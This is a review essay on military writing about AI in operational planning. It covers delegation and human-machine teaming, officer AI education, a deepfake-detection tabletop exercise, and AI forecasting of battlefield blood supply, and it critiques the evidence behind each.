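Hurley and Greene (2025), in *Adopting a Data-Centric Mindset for Operational Planning*, focus on the staff work behind a decision. They say the US advantage will come from developing and carrying out plans faster than the enemy, but that staffs must first "get the data right". Planners still email each other slides and spreadsheets that are soon out of date, and joint planning doctrine has no step for identifying the data a plan needs. They propose that staffs fill in a template before a mission arrives, listing each question, the best source for the answer and how often it needs updating. During mission analysis, staffs would expand the template into a full data collection plan, and data specialists would work alongside the planners.

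Both authors are retired Army officers at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, and the article reports no trial. But the advice to begin with routine personnel and supply reports is sensible, since errors there are easy to catch. A live dashboard can still be wrong if units report what their commanders want to hear. A related problem, according to a summary of another Joint Force Quarterly article, *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (July 2024), is that staffs still struggle to work out which information is relevant even as the tools for gathering it improve.

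Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, think the main obstacle is that people don't use the AI they already have. Their article is about redesigning organizations so that staffs adopt it. The four authors, each from a different service, begin with cognitive warfare, or efforts to shape how people see reality and make choices, such as Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They present faster decisions as a way to compete in cognitive warfare, but expressly leave out how to wage or resist it. They also set aside ethics, trust and the ways an enemy might exploit the tools.

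Its framework has five parts: people, structure, processes, incentives and leadership. Staff officers need to stop treating AI like a search engine and learn to refine its answers over several rounds. Leaders should push decisions down where they can, reward those who use the tools, and learn what AI can and cannot do, which had also concerned Zais in 2020. Three arrangements are possible:

- **Delegation:** the AI decides without a person. The authors think this suits predictable, repeatable work, such as collating reports on whether units are ready.
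- **Interaction:** people and AI take turns, each working on the other's output. This suits ambiguous work such as devising a plan or modeling the enemy.
- **Aggregation:** people and AI judge separately and someone combines the results, so that the AI has something like a vote. This suits comparing finished plans.

This is more useful than a general call for speed because it ties how much is delegated to the task. The treatment of aggregation is the weakest part. A second vote helps if its errors are independent of the first, but when a planner uses the same model to write the plans and then to compare them, the comparison probably doesn't add an independent judgment.

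Silver and colleagues say AI could cut planning from days to hours. Their main evidence is an experiment on office work, in which trained users completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. These gains are useful but much smaller than a cut from days to hours, and the workers had no enemy feeding them false information. In a trial closer to the real job, described in War on the Rocks, military planners used an AI tool less in the later steps of planning, though those who kept using it reported better answers. Continued use may have improved the answers, or planners who were already getting good answers may have been more likely to keep using the tool.

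The paper warns planners not to rely too heavily on machine-generated plans, yet it concludes that human judgment "must not become a brake on progress". Judgment sometimes should be a brake, because a commander may need to stop a fast staff from carrying out a bad plan, and speed only gets a plan with the wrong aim under way sooner. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, from INSS, also at NDU, accepts machine speed in other functions but would keep the decision itself with people, because delegating it would sacrifice too much accountability. The Army War College's research department likewise writes in the foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) that advantage "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation".

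Adoption is now outpacing these arguments. In December 2025, Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini, and told all personnel to build it into their work immediately. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's CSET, advises other commands to learn from the XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop decision aids together. It also recommends using such tools in command centers during real operations, to build experience and give the engineers feedback. This would produce the evidence that JFQ articles mostly lack. But much of the harm from early mistakes would fall on people near the targets, which is a reason to start with tools whose output somebody has time to check.

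### "The wrong race"

In the latest article, *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) entirely reject the race to deploy AI and want the military to pursue "analytic superiority" instead. They define this as the advantage a force gets from collecting and processing data, building models from it and putting the models into military systems, while weakening or preventing the enemy's efforts to do the same. The definition does not require having the newest model, and they argue that a "good enough" model in use is worth more than a better one in a laboratory.

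Their roadmap is a diamond with strategy at the top and infrastructure, models and operations at the other corners. Leaders first decide which uses of data would help most in the war they expect to fight. Technicians set up the computers, obtain and clean the data, and build the model. An operations team then fits the model into a real system, works out tactics for it and decides how people and the machine will share the work. One body oversees all of this, because different military organizations usually handle each part and don't talk to each other enough. At each corner a force can try something new, better or faster, so speed is only one option. The force can also attack the enemy's version, for instance by poisoning the data.

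One of Grossman and Goldman's examples is the Tizzy angle, a rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to guide fighters toward German bombers. A controller drew a line between the two groups and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. The fighters then set off at the same angle from their end of the line. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the crossing point together. Grossman and Goldman say the rule saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. The example is a good case for faster processing, but people still chose which raids to meet, and the need to know the altitude shows how much the speed depended on good data.

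The pixel-locking drones in Ukraine, described earlier, are a different case because their autonomy helped them get past Russian jamming and had little to do with speed. The software compares the patch of the image that the operator marked with patches in later frames, and scores how likely each one is to show the same object. More expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s. Russia regained an advantage in 2025 with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The cable lets a person control the drone all the way to the target, so it achieved much the same result without delegating anything to software.

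Grossman and Goldman count the cable as better "analytic infrastructure". This stretches the term to cover almost any successful piece of equipment, and a theory that fits every success in hindsight is little help in choosing what to buy. They are also too quick to dismiss the most advanced models. They point out that smaller models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, but they do not say whether the smaller ones had been told where to look. The newest model may find a flaw a month before the enemy does, which can be decisive in cyber operations.

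Their criticism of Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 is stronger. They find that it concentrates on computing power and the latest models and has no strategy for choosing which uses matter most. It encourages experiments but provides no way to get successful ones into service. If this is right, the Pentagon could lead in AI models while its staffs still email spreadsheets.

Grossman and Goldman mention delegation only briefly. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires annual reviews of the safeguards in Directive 3000.09, and that Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, seems to have reduced the human confirmation required for AI-assisted strikes in Gaza. The second point deserved more attention, because a headquarters can delegate decisions without choosing to. Suppose two officers each work eight hours a day and split 20 proposed targets between them, which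 gives them 48 minutes per target. If software starts proposing 200 a day, they have less than five minutes for each. If 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, the number of wrong ones rises from one a day to ten. The officers still approve every strike, but with so little time to check, they leave most of the decisions to the software.

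## Human-machine teaming and the training of officers

In human-machine teaming, people and machines divide a task so that each does the part it does better. An analyst might decide what to look for, have software search 10,000 images for it, and then work out what the few hits mean. This is more ambitious than keeping a human in the loop. If software chooses the targets and a person only accepts or rejects them, a human is in the loop but there is little teaming. An officer with less than five minutes to approve each target also adds little to the decision.

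### Robert Work and the centaur

Robert Work promoted human-machine teaming as deputy secretary of defense in the mid-2010s. Breaking Defense (2015) reported that he made it central to the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore the US military's edge over China and Russia. The reasoning was that China could copy or steal technology but not American people. Chess players already called a human and a computer playing together a "centaur".

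In *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Eliason (2017) asked how robots and autonomy would affect the strategy. Work distinguished human-machine collaboration, in which software helps a person make better decisions, from combat teaming, in which a unit fights with machines embedded in it. He wanted something like Iron Man, the film hero in a powered suit, rather than Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. He said the Soviet Union had instead preferred automated strike networks, in which officers would press an "I believe button" and let the machine decide.

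Work was willing to delegate decisions to machines in cyber defense, electronic warfare and probably missile defense, where attacks come too fast for people to respond. In his view, humans would always decide on offensive lethal action, although he thought somebody should revisit the question in 30 years. The line between defense and offense is less clear than this suggests. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire is defensive in purpose, but it kills a crew on their own territory.

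Elsewhere in the interview, Work described machines passing data to each other while "the human literally just watches the information flow" and intervenes when necessary. This supervisory role is closer to the approval chain than to Iron Man. People who only watch get little practice at the task, so they may be slow to notice when the machine goes wrong.

A human-machine team can do worse than the machine alone. Suppose software correctly classifies 90 percent of vehicles as hostile or harmless, an officer gets 80 percent right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 vehicles in every 100, and the software will be right about 18 of those. The team will outperform the software only if the officer settles more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly. That requires some sense of when the software is likely to be wrong, so the case for teaming depends heavily on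 what officers know.

### Hoffman's reviews

Frank Hoffman, then a research fellow at NDU, preferred human-machine teaming to what he called the "overdramatized fascination with autonomous systems". In *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, Hoffman (2023) highly recommended both books under review. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Army infantryman at a Washington think tank, argues that success with AI depends on data, computing power, talent and institutions. Hoffman accepted that the worst obstacle was the government's purchasing bureaucracy. But he thought the book's clearest message was a warning that the military should not become more tolerant of unreliable systems for fear of falling behind.

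*I, Warbot*, by the British scholar Kenneth Payne, distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Payne thought AI could explore known possibilities and combine existing ideas, but could not produce the new kind of idea that an unfamiliar problem demands. He therefore thought AI would make an excellent fighter but a poor strategist. He also described wargames with centaur teams, which pair a person with an AI. He drew no firm conclusion from them, but suggested that the two might achieve more together than apart, while sometimes getting in each other's way.

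Payne wrote in 2021 about programs such as AlphaGo, which plays one board game, and the argument fits the general-purpose models of 2026 much less well. A better reason for caution about AI strategists is that wars are rare and provide little feedback. A program can play millions of games of Go and learn from each result, but nobody can replay a war over Taiwan to see whether another strategy would have worked.

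In 2023, Hoffman considered AI brittle, meaning that it can fail badly in conditions unlike those in its training data, and asked for "rigorous attention to validation". He had also found Scharre's previous book too hopeful about arms control.

Two years later, Hoffman (2025), in *Human, Machine, War*, enthusiastically recommended an anthology on how people and technology should work together. He thought the most powerful chapter was by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan warned that the military had experience only with narrow AI systems, so it knew little about the hazards of connecting many human-machine teams to each other. Hoffman also agreed with the editors that the military should redesign whole processes rather than just add AI to existing ones.

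Hoffman objected that a chapter on Boyd's OODA loop concentrated on making decisions faster and neglected the quality of the information. He thought people often wrongly blame Boyd for the same mistake. The criticism is also fair of much that JFQ has printed about speed.

Hoffman's support for teaming did not change between the reviews, but his concern shifted from whether a single tool works to what happens when an organization depends on many. Some of this shift probably reflects the books he was reviewing. The anthology ends with two sets of conclusions, one by the editors and one by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hoffman found the editors' version more interesting but thought the models' version best captured the book's central argument, that technology should complement human judgment.

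### What officers should know

According to Zais, most senior leaders in 2020 knew little about AI. They had learned their trade in counterinsurgency, which rewarded strength, perseverance and diligence. Zais argued that unless they were taught about AI, they would make national security decisions with tools they did not fully understand and rely too much on consultants and vendors. He compared them to an officer making strategic decisions about land forces without any education in maneuver warfare.

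Zais thought that leaders who had learned enough would stop looking for an AI solution to every problem. They would expect slow and possibly disappointing returns, because an AI project is closer to research than to buying a known service. They would also hire four or five data engineers for every data scientist.

This is sensible, and a leader can follow it without much mathematics. Zais was less convincing when he asked leaders to know which kind of machine learning a vendor is offering, such as logistic regression or decision trees. A general who learns that a product uses a decision tree still does not know how often the product is wrong. The four methods Zais listed also do not include the large language models that staffs now use.

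War college courses last only ten months, so a new topic has to displace an old one. In *Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, Ward (2021), a professor at the National War College, explained how the college could choose which emerging technologies to teach. Ward compared an industry association's top ten emerging technologies with a Congressional Research Service list of military ones. Only AI and quantum computing were on both, and Ward chose AI, together with machine learning. Students would learn the vocabulary and concepts, and then the uses, limits and concerns, in one or two lessons with readings, a guest speaker and a seminar.

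Comparing the lists this way rules out anything that only armed forces want, such as hypersonic missiles. That is defensible at a college that studies economic as well as military power, and almost any method would have selected AI. The bigger weakness is that one or two lessons can teach vocabulary but leave almost no time for practice. Ward considered adding an exercise in which students would pick the most disruptive use of AI and decide how much to spend on it, but warned that it would take a lot of class time.

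By 2025 the debate had shifted to whether students should use AI themselves. James Lacey of Marine Corps University wanted the colleges to embrace it fully, while another contributor to War on the Rocks sought a middle way that would not undermine students' intellectual development.

### Cruickshank's five levels

In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, Cruickshank (2023), a researcher at West Point, considered the whole force rather than only senior leaders. He thought the military should give priority to training more people at lower levels of skill, whereas most commentators vaguely proposed "AI experts in uniform". He expected contractors to build most AI systems and most troops only to use them. Very few people in uniform would design new systems, but some would have to maintain existing ones, because a model gets worse as the world becomes less like its training data.

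| Level | Work | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Operate AI equipment and notice when it malfunctions | Basic concepts, taught when the equipment arrives |
| Leaders and acquisition staff | Find problems that suit AI and evaluate what contractors offer | Courses at staff and war colleges |
| Technicians | Maintain models and data | Hands-on courses in programming, cloud computing and adjusting models |
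| Functionaries | Do harder maintenance and build custom tools for a unit | A master's degree and a tour of practical work |
| Experts | Practice AI full time | Advanced degrees and long experience |

The number of people at each level should fall exponentially as the technical skill rises. Cruickshank compared this to Army medicine, where every soldier learns emergency procedures, medics and aid stations do more, and a few surgeons work at trauma centers. Experts are expensive to train, and their skills fade if the military gives them too little to do. He suggested training some of them in the Army Reserve, since reservists can practice AI in civilian jobs.

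The argument is persuasive about the shape of the workforce but doesn't give the size of any level. It also leaves out the new safety review that a weapon may need after a technician retrains its software. Technicians could more safely start with tools such as maintenance forecasts.

The services have since moved toward both broad AI education and specialist expertise. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026) describes a plan, approved in April, to recruit, train and keep top AI professionals. The Army has begun creating a career field for technical experts, according to SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) reported that RAND recommended a series of short certificates for other officers, fitted to their career fields.

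### Can general education help with a particular system?

Cruickshank conceded that malfunctions are largely "application-specific". Google Maps goes wrong for different reasons than the detection software in a digital camera, so an officer who understands machine learning in general may not recognize a bad output from either. General education can teach the officer to ask what data went into the model, how often it misses things or raises false alarms, and whether current conditions resemble those of the test. Someone still has to answer those questions for each system, and the officer needs practice with it, including cases where it fails.

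A certificate is therefore weak evidence of competence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* describes a proposed section of the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would require people in critical acquisition jobs to demonstrate proficiency, including AI literacy. The section would bar the department from accepting completed training or certificates as sufficient proof.

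Designers can also help. The foreword to Pfaff's monograph calls for systems that "expose uncertainty" and "encourage critical inquiry". A tool that shows a confidence level for its answer and how it performed in similar cases is more useful to an officer than one that gives only the answer.

### The deepfake exercise

JFQ's most detailed account of officers dealing with a flawed AI tool is *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tabletop exercise that NDU's College of Information and Cyberspace ran in September 2023. In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles in a discussion while a moderator feeds them new events. IQT, an investment organization that works with US intelligence agencies, designed this one with Luminos.Law, a law firm specializing in AI liability. The college's students are typically lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians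 of similar rank, and some come from other countries.

For more than 90 minutes, the students played a team that responds to AI failures at a US intelligence agency. The roles were a data scientist, a senior analyst, a deputy director, a foreign liaison officer, and people responsible for law and privacy, communications, and information security. In the scenario, analysts had used a tool called FakeFinder to judge whether an important video was a deepfake (a fake made with AI). The team first received a report alleging that the tool performed badly. The moderator then escalated the scenario so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan appeared imminent.

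FakeFinder is fictional in the exercise, but its flaws are based on real test results. In 2021 IQT examined the top models from a public deepfake detection contest. One was six times as likely to misclassify a genuine video as fake when it showed an East Asian face as when it showed a White face.

Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer for 20 years, played the senior analyst. She distrusted FakeFinder from the start and wanted to keep the team's confidence in its assessment at medium to low while human analysts checked the video. She also wanted any mistake to count as a failure of the tool and not of intelligence, which put her in conflict with the data scientist. As the invasion approached, the team argued about the risk of reporting nothing. The team went ahead with the intelligence but was wrong, and the president's senior adviser sharply rebuked them.

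Commander Hermie Mendoza, playing the deputy director, tried to get people to speak candidly and put off the question of blame. She worried most that people come to trust a machine's results with repeated use and may carry its errors into other work. Pagano-Wallace concluded that analysts need to know how their tools are made and state clearly how far they trust them. She also thought the team had been slow because its members came from different seminars and barely knew each other.

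The authors conclude that retraining a model cannot remove all such flaws, and that leaders must also decide how to express confidence in its results and who is responsible for mistakes. This is reasonable, but the exercise also shows that a general suspicion of AI does little to help an officer judge a particular result. Suppose one video in ten is fake, the tool catches 80 percent of fakes, and it wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine videos of White faces and 12 percent of those of East Asian faces. A flagged video is then about 82 percent likely to be fake if the face is White, but only about 43 percent likely if the face is East Asian.

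If the tool instead labels a video genuine, the chance that it is fake is about 2 percent for both groups, so the known flaw makes little difference. Pagano-Wallace recalled trying to make the deputy director less certain that the video was real, which suggests that the team's mistake was believing a fake. If so, her distrust was right, but the flaw IQT had found was not a good reason for it.

A single tabletop exercise cannot show how often officers trust a bad tool. The designers wrote the plot, so the team's failure does not measure how real teams perform. The exercise had no comparison group, and the article does not give the number of participants. The only two students whose reactions it describes are among its authors. No one tested whether the students handled real tools better afterward. The college could learn more by running the exercise many times, making the video genuine in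 half the runs and giving half the teams the tool's error rates. It would then see whether knowing the error rates improves decisions or just makes officers more hesitant.

### Blood for the battlefield

In Joint Force Quarterly (2026), Andrew Hall and four colleagues propose using human-machine teaming for a more practical purpose, supplying blood. This Hall is an Air Force colonel who commands a surgical squadron, not the analyst who wrote about weapon safety. Military medics most want a kind of type O whole blood that they can give to almost anyone. It lasts at most 35 days from donation, and testing and shipping use up some of that time. In recent years more blood has expired unused while some commands' requests have gone unmet.

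Hall and colleagues would have AI use troop movements, past casualties and other conditions to forecast how much blood each place needs. Their main tool is a digital twin, a virtual model of the supply system updated with live data. Planners could use it to test a decision before acting on it. Radio tags on each unit of blood would report its type, location and expiration date, and software would plan routes and send some deliveries by drone. AI would also help choose when and where to hold blood drives. It is sensible to have machines handle data that would overwhelm a person while people make the decisions. Hall and colleagues expect medics to remain better than AI at treating the wounded in chaotic conditions, and they warn about lost connections and cyberattacks.

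The article proposes a system but reports no trial. Its evidence comes mostly from civilian medicine and the supply of drugs and food, where demand is easier to predict than casualties in a war with China. Part of the problem may not need AI. Donated blood lasts 35 days, but donors must wait 56 days before giving again, so a base that took blood from all of its donors on the same day would have none between day 35 and day 56. Planners could avoid this gap by staggering donations on a calendar.

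Three of the five authors had also worked on an earlier study with measured results, *Military Blood Supply and Distribution in USCENTCOM*, by Hall, Olsen and colleagues. It describes how the US command for the Middle East began giving priority to stored whole blood in March 2023. The command set minimum stocks based on the number of operating beds and the number of teams treating people where they were wounded. Orders for packed red cells, which whole blood partly replaced, fell by 54 percent. The drop shows that military units switched products and suggests that a simple rule can change a supply system, but it doesn't show that less blood was wasted. A trial of the AI forecasts should compare them with a similar rule, counting how many units of blood expire and how many requests go unmet under each.
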